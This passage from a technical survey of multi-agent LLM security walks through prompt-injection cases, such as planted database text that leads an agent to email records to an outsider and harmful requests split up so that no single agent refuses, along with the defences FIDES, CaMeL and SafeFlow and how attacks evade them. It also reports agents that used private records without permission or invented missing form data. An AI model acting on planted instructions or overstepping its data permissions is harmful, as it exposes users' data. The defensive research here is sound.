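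The chain is the closest of these to a one-way graph, and it did worst on code. Its agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested a program in that order, and they refused only 8.1% of requests at the planning stage. Hagag and colleagues suggest that by the time a request reached the later agents, it looked like an ordinary specification. The chain also did worst on the desktop, but there were only 44 tasks, so the gap between 4.5% and 15.9% is five tasks.

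In the browser, the team with two specialists completed 95.2% of harmless tasks, slightly more than the single agent's 92.9%, so a test using only harmless tasks wouldn't have revealed the problem.

The results depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks, however the researchers divided the roles, and none of the coding tasks. With two specialists, Qwen3-VL's completion rate in the browser rose from 9% to 40%, and Llama 70B's rose from 27% to 42%. Hagag and colleagues also let agents read each other's full history, using two team shapes in each of the three environments, but this consistently helped in only one of the six cases.

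The firm could run into the same problem. Suppose a client wants to hide money from a court. Researcher gets a question about foreign trusts and Rates looks up some prices, and neither request is suspicious. Using the same task text for every client protects secrets but makes this problem worse, because the other agents can no longer tell from the task what the work is for. Intake reads the whole file, so it should decide whether the firm takes the case, and ordinary code should stop Redactor, Researcher and Writer if Intake refuses. Rates can run either way, so that whether it runs reveals nothing about the file.

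### Labels for secrecy and trust

A fixed graph is a coarse control because it allows or blocks a connection regardless of what the message contains. An arrow from Redactor to Researcher allows a summary that still includes the client's name, just as it allows a clean one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes a similar point about sandboxes, which control whether an agent gets some information but not how the agent uses it.

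Labels let the system base its controls on the data. A secrecy label records who may read something, and a trust label records whether a stranger could have written or altered it. The software attaches labels when data enter the system and copies them to whatever an agent makes from those data. In the simplest scheme, data are either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted.

A model mixes everything in its context, so it is hard to tell which input a given sentence came from. The cautious rule is to give an agent's answer the strictest combination of the labels on everything it read:

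$$\ell(a_v) = \ell(q) \sqcup \ell(x_v) \sqcup \bigsqcup_{u \in \mathrm{Pa}(v)} \ell(a_u).$$

Here $\ell$ is a label and $\sqcup$ is the combining operation from Denning's lattice. Combining secret with public gives secret, and combining trusted with untrusted gives untrusted. If the labels are lists of names instead of two levels, only people on every source's reader list may read the mixture, and its possible authors are all the people on any source's author list. If the partner and the assistant may read the file, and the partner and the accountant may read the bill, only the partner may read a letter based on both.

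For the firm's five agents, suppose the task is public and trusted, the firm's staff wrote the client file, and the prices come from a source the firm trusts.

| Agent | What it reads besides the task | Label on its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | client file (secret, trusted) | secret, trusted |
| Redactor | Intake's summary (secret, trusted) | secret, trusted, then public after a check |
| Researcher | redacted version (public, trusted), web pages (public, untrusted) | public, untrusted |
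| Rates | prices (public, trusted) | public, trusted |
| Writer | Researcher's findings (public, untrusted), Rates's answer (public, trusted) | public, untrusted |

Two rules use these labels. No agent may send secret data to the web, and untrusted data may not determine any action with lasting effects.

The labeling rules need an exception for Redactor's answer. If Redactor turns Anna Berg's request into a general question about when a director may sell shares before a merger, the question contains no private detail. But the cautious rule still labels it secret, because Redactor wrote it after reading a secret. Researcher's queries would inherit that label, and the first rule would block them all.

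The firm therefore needs declassification, which means deliberately lowering a message's label after checking the message. A program outside Redactor's control can search the message for the names of clients and their employers, limit its length, and relabel it as public if it passes. Redactor shouldn't relabel its own message, because a planted instruction could cause it to do so. If the program misses an identifying description, every later agent treats the secret as public.

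Trust labels can protect this step. If the file contains a stranger's email, Intake's summary is labeled secret and untrusted. The program can then refuse to declassify anything based on that summary without human review. The graph alone couldn't do this, because its arrow from Redactor to Researcher is the same whether or not a stranger wrote part of the file.

The letter is untrusted because it draws on web pages, so under the second rule the software can't post it automatically, but a member of staff can read and approve it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, call this kind of step "endorsement", which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, whereas "declassification" releases restricted data. They also warn that even a one-bit answer can be dangerous. If a workflow checks whether a draft is approved for release, a "yes" can send a confidential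 document out of the organisation. The software therefore has to check that whoever answers has the authority to approve the release.

### FIDES

Under the cautious rule, once an agent with tools reads one untrusted email, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the software must block most of its useful actions. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, addresses this problem within a single agent by hiding data from it.

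FIDES labels every message, tool argument and tool result. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the agent's context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. To summarise an email, the agent can have a separate model with no tools read the variable and put the summary in a new variable. The agent's context stays trusted, so the agent can still send the summary.

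Before each tool call, the software checks the labels. It allows an action with lasting consequences only if untrusted data didn't influence the decision to take it, and it sends data only to people allowed to read it. The rules can treat parts of one action differently. For example, they can require the recipient of a message to come from a trusted source without requiring the same of the text.

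The researchers prove a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Once the sequence of tool calls is fixed, a secret can't change what those calls write to public places. But a secret can still leak by influencing which calls the agent makes, as in AgentTell. The researchers judged full noninterference too restrictive because it would rule out almost any publicly visible tool call after the agent had read a secret.

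The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat program Slack, and 36 goals for an attacker who plants text in the data. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded when there was no defence, and 21 succeeded with FIDES but no rule checks. With the rule checks on, AgentDojo's scoring counted 3 successes, but the researchers examined them and found that none were real.

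Planted instructions also had no real successes against an ordinary agent with the same rules, so the protection came from the rules. Hiding data raised the share of tasks the agent completed under those rules by an average of 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with the reasoning model o1.

The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so FIDES had labels that matched the attacks exactly. A firm has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from. FIDES also doesn't stop planted text from spoiling a summary, because the separate model that reads an email can still follow instructions in it.

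### CaMeL and the gap between agents

CaMeL keeps untrusted data away from planning. One model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a complete program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted data when the program calls for it. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks security rules before each tool call. Planted text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo.

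Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether a team of agents is safe if each one runs CaMeL. They built a team in which an orchestrator asks one agent to fetch job applicants' details from a database, summarises them, and asks another agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outsider. The orchestrator and the database agent treated the stored text as data, so the planted instruction didn't change their programs. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its request to the sending agent. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user, so it wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the outsider.

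They call this boundary laundering, and they prove that it can happen in any team where agents call other agents as tools, if the team has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data. The proof assumes that agents can return any tool's result to their caller and can use one tool's result in a call to another tool. Some request from the user will then let the untrusted data shape an agent's instructions. An agent that reads the data can pass them down to an agent it calls, or return them to its caller, which can include them in its next request.

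Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction that the receiving agent's planning model reads and named variables that it can't read. The instruction may not depend on any tool's output, so everything that came from tools travels in the variables. The interpreter enforces this split and keeps the record of each value's origin as it moves between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that untrusted data then can't add a step to any agent's plan, though it can still affect which existing branch the plan follows. The current software may fail to enforce this in some cases, because it inherits the gap in CaMeL's tracking that Garby and colleagues found.

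To measure the effect, they turned AgentDojo into a benchmark for teams, MultiAgentDojo, and ran 949 attacks on each model under each arrangement. These are the percentages that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
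| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Putting CaMeL in each agent removed almost all the successful attacks. Multi-CaMeL's measured advantage over that setup comes from about nine attacks out of 4,745, all cases of boundary laundering. The theorem is a better reason than the percentages to worry about messages between agents, because an attacker who knew about the gap could target it. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, but this doesn't show that it is immune, because the attacks didn't adapt to the model.

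The researchers ran all these tests with CaMeL's security rules switched off. The results show whether planted text can add actions, but not whether it can corrupt or leak data within an approved plan.

Multi-CaMeL covers trees, in which each agent has one parent that calls it and receives its reply. Peters-Gill and colleagues think it could extend to DAGs if an agent starts afresh each time a new parent calls it, but they leave this to future work. The firm can already apply the same principle. It can't hide Researcher's findings in a variable, because Writer has to read them, but Writer has no tools, like CaMeL's second model. If ordinary code takes the address for the approved letter from the client's record, a hostile web page may corrupt the letter's text but can't change who receives it.

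### SafeFlow

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it would carry out a harmful request like those in Hagag and colleagues' tests unless the model refused or a security rule blocked it. In *SafeFlow*, Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026) try to catch both planted text and harmful requests, including requests that look harmless once an orchestrator has split them up.

SafeFlow uses seven labels. Two mark protected sources, such as passwords, and four mark risky actions: sending data outside, running code, running privileged commands, and making destructive changes. The seventh marks attempts to override instructions. A model assigns labels to the request, and the software copies them along a graph of tasks, messages and tool calls. An explanation from a model can't remove a label. The software holds irreversible actions until the rest of the work is done, then applies fixed rules to the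 whole graph. For example, the rules block an email if a path leads to it from a password, even if three agents each handled one harmless-looking step.

Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on four benchmarks: ASB, AgentHarm, RedCode and SafeArena. On average, attacks succeeded 69.3% of the time without a defence, 27.5% with the best competing defence and 12.7% with SafeFlow. The agents still completed about 91% of harmless tasks, compared with 95% without a defence. When agents could pass only three of the seven data labels to each other, the attack success rate rose to 22.8%.

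SafeFlow has no proof of security. Its rules are fixed, but they rely on labels and summaries produced by a model, which can miss things. Attacks designed to hide the evidence succeeded 22.7% of the time, and attacks using the most effective of four standard ways to disguise a harmful request succeeded 32.3% of the time. Attacks with text aimed at SafeFlow's own model succeeded at most 15.4% of the time.

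### Influence without copied words

The main objection to tracking data is that text can influence what a model does even if the model copies none of its words. In a test case from *Ghost in the Agent*, a planted search result makes an agent send its research to an outside server instead of using it in a program. The research contains none of the planted text, so a tracker that looks for copied passages in what the agent sends would not detect the attack.

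The cautious rule avoids this problem by labelling everything an agent writes after reading untrusted text. But it also labels answers that the text didn't influence, and the system becomes less useful as labels spread. A missing path in the graph doesn't have this weakness, because it blocks every kind of influence.

NeuroTaint, the tracking system in *Ghost in the Agent*, tries to detect influence more precisely. For each sensitive action, it looks for copied words and then for passages with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it asks a model whether the agent would have done the same thing if the suspicious text had been replaced with neutral text. This resembles the test that swaps the client file, except that NeuroTaint has a model predict the result instead of rerunning the agent.

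The researchers compared NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES, which treats a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action as strong evidence that the source influenced the action. Their own benchmark, TaintBench, has 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. The source influences the action in half of the scenarios.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of influence found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
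| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Influence on a decision without copied content, out of 40 | 37 | 17 |

NeuroTaint got an F1 score of 0.928 and the baseline got 0.522, where F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The baseline flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests it may not have worked properly there. But in the other 16 frameworks, it flagged about 68% of the cases with influence and 66% of those without, so it still barely told them apart.

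This comparison is less fair to FIDES than it looks. FIDES is designed to block actions that might be unsafe, so blocking a harmless one makes the system less useful but not less secure. TaintBench counts that as an error. The researchers also designed the benchmark around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for. On InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two existing benchmarks that test for unsafe actions, FIDES and NeuroTaint scored almost the same.

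NeuroTaint also works only from the log of a finished run, so it can't stop Researcher from sending a query. But a member of staff must approve the letter before it goes out, so the firm could run NeuroTaint first and show the reviewer which web pages seem to have shaped the advice.

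## What does withholding information cost?

Labels and missing arrows also stop information from reaching agents that could use it. Suppose the client must decide by Friday and Redactor removes the date because it could identify the case. Researcher then finds advice that takes weeks to follow, and Writer puts it in the letter.

### The missing transit visa

Gong and colleagues describe a team of agents planning a trip abroad. One agent finds flights, another checks the visa rules, and a third writes the itinerary. The flight agent picks a route with a stop in a third country. The graph has no arrow from the flight agent to the visa agent, so the visa agent applies the rules for a direct flight. As a result, the itinerary leaves out a transit visa the traveller needs.

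An information gap occurs when one agent has evidence that a second agent needs, but none of the second agent's parents passes it on, and the second agent can't work it out from the task. In the trip example, the two agents are on separate branches. A gap can also occur along a path, when the agents in between drop a fact. In one test case, the first agent got an ID number from an online service, the agents after it left the number out, and the last agent told the user that it had no results.

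Gong and colleagues tried 28,560 extra arrows on four benchmarks to see how common gaps are. Only 613 (2.1%) delivered a fact that the receiving agent lacked and then used. About half of these connected separate branches, and the rest skipped over agents that had dropped the fact.

### Adding one arrow and checking the result

Their system, SPLICE, repairs gaps after the original team has finished:

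1. A small program predicts how well each answer will score, and SPLICE works on the half with the lowest predictions.
2. SPLICE lists the missing arrows that run from an earlier agent to a later one in topological order, so that no new arrow can create a loop. It picks the arrow that seems most likely to change the final answer.
3. The agent at the start of the arrow writes a message for the agent at the other end. The message concentrates on names and numbers that the receiver's subtask mentions but its parents' answers don't.
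4. The receiver and its descendants run again.
5. A small language model compares the two runs and estimates the probability $p_b$ that the new answer is better and the probability $p_h$ that it is worse.

SPLICE keeps the new answer only if

$$p_b\,(1-r) > p_h\,r,$$

where $r$ is the predicted score of the original answer, from 0 to 1. The better the original, the less SPLICE can gain by replacing it and the more it can lose. In one case, the original answer correctly told the user that a link-shortening tool had failed. After SPLICE added an arrow, the last agent wrote a smooth tutorial that didn't mention the failure. The model gave the new answer a 37% chance of being better and only a 6% chance of being worse. But $r$ was 0.94, so the left side was 0.022 and the right side 0.056, and SPLICE kept the original. The tutorial would have scored zero.

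| | Score on web tool use | Cost | Mean score on four other benchmarks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 0.635 | 1.00 | 0.665 | 1.00 |
| Every possible arrow added | 0.651 | 1.75 | 0.673 | 1.71 |
| SPLICE | 0.686 | 1.44 | 0.703 | 1.25 |

SPLICE raised the score by 8.0% on web tool use and by 5.7% on the other benchmarks, which cover question answering and planning. Adding every possible arrow cost more and helped less. It also reduced the share of web requests the team handled completely from 39.6% to 34.4%, because new messages sometimes made correct answers wrong.

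The delivered information accounts for only part of SPLICE's gain. When the researchers reran the same agents without any new message and used SPLICE to choose between the two answers, the web score still rose to 0.667. Over 60% of the improvement therefore comes from having a second try and a good way to choose between the answers.

### What a new arrow opens

Each added arrow also gives an agent access to something the designer had withheld. If the firm runs Rates first, SPLICE can choose from six missing arrows:

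| New arrow | What the receiver would read |
|---|---|
| Rates to Intake, Redactor or Researcher | an answer based on public prices |
| Redactor to Writer | the redacted version |
| Intake to Writer | the unredacted summary |
| Intake to Researcher | the unredacted summary |

The last one would give the client's details to an agent with web access. SPLICE might well choose it, because it ranks arrows by their likely effect on the answer and doesn't account for who may read what. Rejecting the new answer afterwards wouldn't help, since Researcher's queries would already have gone out and SPLICE doesn't undo tool calls. The firm would therefore have to give SPLICE a list of permitted arrows before the run.

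The order also determines which arrows SPLICE can add. Because Rates comes first, no new arrow can lead into it, so it stays isolated from the client file. If Rates came after Intake, SPLICE could add an arrow from Intake to Rates.

### An ideal decision-maker never gains from seeing less

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, compare a DAG of agents with a single ideal decision-maker who sees everything the agents see. Let $H$ be all the available information and $M$ a message that someone writes from it. Let $V$ be the lowest average loss that anyone could achieve with given information, where a loss is a penalty for a bad decision. Then

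$$V(M) \ge V(H).$$

Someone who has $H$ can do at least as well as a reader of the message $M$, because they could write $M$ themselves and then decide as that reader would. Similarly, extra information can't hurt an ideal decision-maker, who can always ignore it. So no arrangement of agents can beat an ideal decision-maker who has all their inputs.

Ao and colleagues also calculate how much a message loses. For a yes-or-no forecast judged by the Brier score, their result becomes

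$$V(M) - V(H) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_H - p_M)^2\bigr],$$

where $p_H$ and $p_M$ are the probabilities that an ideal forecaster would give with the full information and with the message alone. Suppose the client file would justify a forecast of 90% in half of all cases and 50% in the other half, but Redactor's message reads the same in both. The best forecast from the message is 70%, which is 20 points off each time, so the Brier score is worse by $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

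Under the data-processing inequality, a vague message therefore limits how well Researcher can do its job as well as what it can leak.

Ao and colleagues tested this with 200 multiple-choice questions and the model GPT-4.1 mini. A single agent answered 90.7% correctly. In the relays, the first agent read the question and wrote an analysis without answering. Each later agent read only the previous agent's message, and the last one chose the final answer.

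| Agents | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% |
| 2 | 41.2% |
| 3 | 43.5% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

Five agents did slightly worse than guessing, which would score 25%. This test is harsher than most uses of a DAG because the later agents never saw the question or the possible answers, whereas under the firm's reading rule every agent receives the task.

The form of the agents' messages made a large difference to accuracy. In a smaller test with 50 questions and three agents, the team got 58.1% right when the agents wrote prose and 75.2% when they passed on a probability for each answer.

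### When the deciding agent reads only a report

A report can also lose distinctions without leaving out any facts. In *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, Fernandez (2026) studied a chain of three agents that checks political claims. The Collector writes a neutral report on the claim, the Evaluator writes a critical assessment of the report, and the Decider reads only the assessment and gives a verdict.

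The 50 test claims were spread evenly over five verdicts, from "pants on fire" to "mostly true". With GPT-4.1 mini, Decider rated 90% of them "half true" or "barely true" and none "mostly true". With 500 claims, those two verdicts made up 91.4% of the total. A single agent spread its verdicts more widely.

To find where the distinctions disappear, Fernandez used a program that turns each text into a point in space, with similar texts close together. He averaged the points for each true verdict and measured how far apart the averages were. Collector's reports left this distance almost unchanged, while Evaluator's assessments reduced it by 10.3%. The reduction was 28.2% for film reviews and 9.1% for descriptions of emergency patients. (An earlier version of the paper gave 41.7% for political claims, but some of its prompts were in Italian and the claims in English.)

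The distances are weaker evidence than the verdicts. Group averages differ by chance, and the difference shrinks with the square root of the group's size. When nothing altered Collector's reports, the distance was about 0.43 with 10 claims per verdict and 0.14 with 100. With ten times as many claims, a chance difference of 0.43 would shrink to $0.43/\sqrt{10} = 0.136$, so chance could account for nearly all of the distance in the political claims. The 10.3% reduction may mainly mean that Evaluator's texts all sound alike.

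Fernandez also changed Evaluator's instructions, using a new sample of 500 claims:

| What Evaluator did | Distance between verdicts | Most common verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the report on unchanged | 0.142 | false |
| Criticised the claim | 0.118 | barely true, half true |
| Weighed both sides | 0.102 | half true |
| Looked for reasons to believe the claim | 0.205 | mostly true, true |

The last column shows that the slant of the middle agent's instructions largely determined the verdict, whatever the distances mean. At the firm, Writer similarly depends on Researcher's account of its findings. If Researcher turns strong evidence into a balanced summary, Writer can't tell. Fernandez suggests asking for specifics, such as the evidence on each side and what would separate one verdict from the next, instead of a general evaluation.

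### Why real models can do better with less

Models often adopt another agent's wrong answer, whereas an ideal decision-maker would give it little weight. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested this by keeping an agent's evidence the same and changing only the message from the agent before it. With the message, agents abandoned up to 32% of the answers they had previously got right. In 94% of the cases examined, the agent switched to the specific wrong answer in the message. Removing the wrong messages recovered part of the loss.

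One remedy is to have agents answer before they read each other's work. *DarkForest* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this with three small models. Each model answers alone, then ordinary code groups matching answers and scores each group by its models' past accuracy, their stated confidence, and how often that combination of models has been right. If two models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement counts for less. A coordinator reads a short summary of the groups, without the models' full reasoning, and picks an answer. The code can overrule the coordinator if the evidence for another answer is strong.

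Li and colleagues compared DarkForest with debate, in which models read each other's reasoning and revise their answers, and with a simple vote among answers produced separately. These are the percentages correct:

| Benchmark | Debate | Simple vote | DarkForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 57.4 | 71.8 | 76.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 64.0 | 68.0 | 84.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 55.9 | 53.0 | 58.4 |
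| Science (GPQA) | 35.9 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| Finance (FinQA) | 3.7 | 6.3 | 15.7 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 57.6 | 65.0 | 68.0 |

DarkForest beat debate on all six benchmarks, but it also learned from practice questions how much to trust each model, which debate did not. The simple vote had no such help and still beat debate on five of the six, which is better evidence that independence itself is useful. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones may be harder to mislead.

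Sharing can still help when an answer has parts that other models can use. In programming, a method that let the models exchange their work scored 86.0%, slightly above DarkForest, but used almost five times as many tokens.

These results don't contradict the theorem, which is about what a perfect reasoner could do with the information. They suggest withholding other agents' conclusions from an agent that has its own evidence, but they give no reason to withhold their evidence. The visa agent, for example, needed to know about the stop in a third country but didn't need the flight agent's opinion on visas.

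### Agents that fill the gap themselves

An agent that lacks a fact may look for it. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave web agents forms to fill in for four tasks: a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical intake. In the main test, the user supplied a summary with everything the form required except one item, such as an order number. The missing item was in more sensitive records, such as the user's full order history, which the agent could open but had no permission to use.

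The website's optional fields came with friendly advice, for example that a backup contact might help with changes to a booking, but the site contained no prompt injection. An agent that had opened the sensitive records to find one number had also seen many other private details that it could enter in these fields. Doing so counted as a leak, but filling in the required item didn't.

Cheong and colleagues compared five conditions, using three browser-agent programs and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The first row is for an ordinary website and the others are for the website with the friendly advice. The last column is derived from the other two.

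| What the agent received | Completed the task | Completed it without a leak | Share of completed tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the records, no summary | 62.0% | 29.7% | 52% |
| Summary with one item missing | 41.1% | 10.3% | 75% |
| Complete summary | 59.1% | 31.1% | 47% |
| Incomplete summary, advice to avoid sensitive records | 38.3% | 20.8% | 46% |
| Incomplete summary, rules against using them | 29.8% | 23.3% | 22% |

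Leaving one item out of the summary cut the share of tasks completed without a leak from 31.1% to 10.3%. Strict rules raised that share to 23.3%, but the agents then completed fewer than a third of the tasks. The paper's introduction says that leaks persisted in 77% of completed tasks under these rules, but that figure seems to be the share of all runs that either failed or leaked.

The paper also reports that agents disclosed, on average, about 37% of the available private information in the tasks they completed with an item missing. This figure is not the share of runs with a leak.

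Some agents invented the missing item instead of looking for it. When the job application lacked an email address, three of the six models in the main browser program made one up every time. This leaked nothing, but it gave the employer a false address. Under the strict rules, two models wrote "N/A" in required fields of the travel form, which counted as a failure.

Checking the form just before the agent submitted it worked better than instructions. A separate model compared each optional field with the user's summary and cleared any that the summary didn't support. This cut disclosures about the user and about other people by more than 96% each, without reducing the share of completed tasks. But the agent had still read the sensitive records. The check also skipped required fields, where GPT-5.4 sometimes put private details.

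The agents in these tests could open the records, so the limits were only instructions. If the firm keeps the client file where Researcher can't open it, Researcher can't fetch a missing fact from it but can still make one up. The firm should therefore let agents report a missing fact, and have ordinary code pass the report to a member of staff, who can decide whether to supply the fact.

### How secrecy labels spread

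Labels also have a drawback, because they spread under the cautious rule and the software then blocks more and more actions. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the arrangement of agents affects this, using a simulation without any language models.

Each simulated task consists of 20 tool calls, some of which need the results of others. The program divides the calls at random among five agents and marks some calls as sensitive. An agent gets a secrecy label if it makes a sensitive call or receives data from a labelled agent, and it keeps the label until the end of the task. The dependencies between tool calls form a DAG, but the networks of agents don't, because the links between agents work in both directions.

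Gregory and colleagues measure lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that are sensitive or made by a labelled agent, since the software might block any of these. Some loss is unavoidable, so they also run each task on a baseline network, which directly links every pair of agents that need each other's results and has no other links. The excess loss is the loss above that baseline. If 12 of 20 calls count towards the loss in some network and 11 do in the baseline, the loss is 60% and the excess is 5 percentage points.

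With four sensitive calls, the excess was about 5 points for a star, 4 for a hierarchy and 3 for a ring. A complete network had none. Across nine networks, the correlation between lost usefulness and density, the share of possible links that exist, was −0.96. This is a rank correlation, so it means that the denser networks almost always lost less. (Five of the nine were random networks, one for each setting, so the exact figure could change with other random draws.)

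Sparse networks do badly because data have to pass through agents that don't need them. In a ring, an agent may have to send a secret through a neighbour, and that neighbour then carries the secret label for the rest of the task. In a star, everything goes through the hub, so once the hub has handled one secret, whatever it forwards counts as secret.

This seems to contradict *Topology Matters*, in which Liu and colleagues found that the complete network generally leaked most, but the links in the two studies work differently. In their experiment, every agent read all its neighbours' answers in every round, so each extra link exposed more. In the simulation, a link carries data only when a task requires it, so an unused link exposes nothing and a direct link keeps data from passing through other agents.

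Extra links still add work in the simulation, because someone has to monitor them. A complete network has 10 links with five agents and 190 with 20. Using more agents reduced the spread of labels, since each agent then handled fewer calls. Giving the sensitive calls to only a few agents also helped in every kind of network. But no arrangement removed the loss entirely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification. The share of labelled calls is only a rough guide to usefulness, because a real system could let a labelled agent do harmless things, such as arithmetic.

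In the firm's graph, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, every arrow carries the parent's whole answer on every run, so an extra arrow always exposes something. But a direct arrow can be safer than a route through another agent. This is another reason to send the client's name directly to Writer, since the indirect route would pass through Researcher, which has web access.
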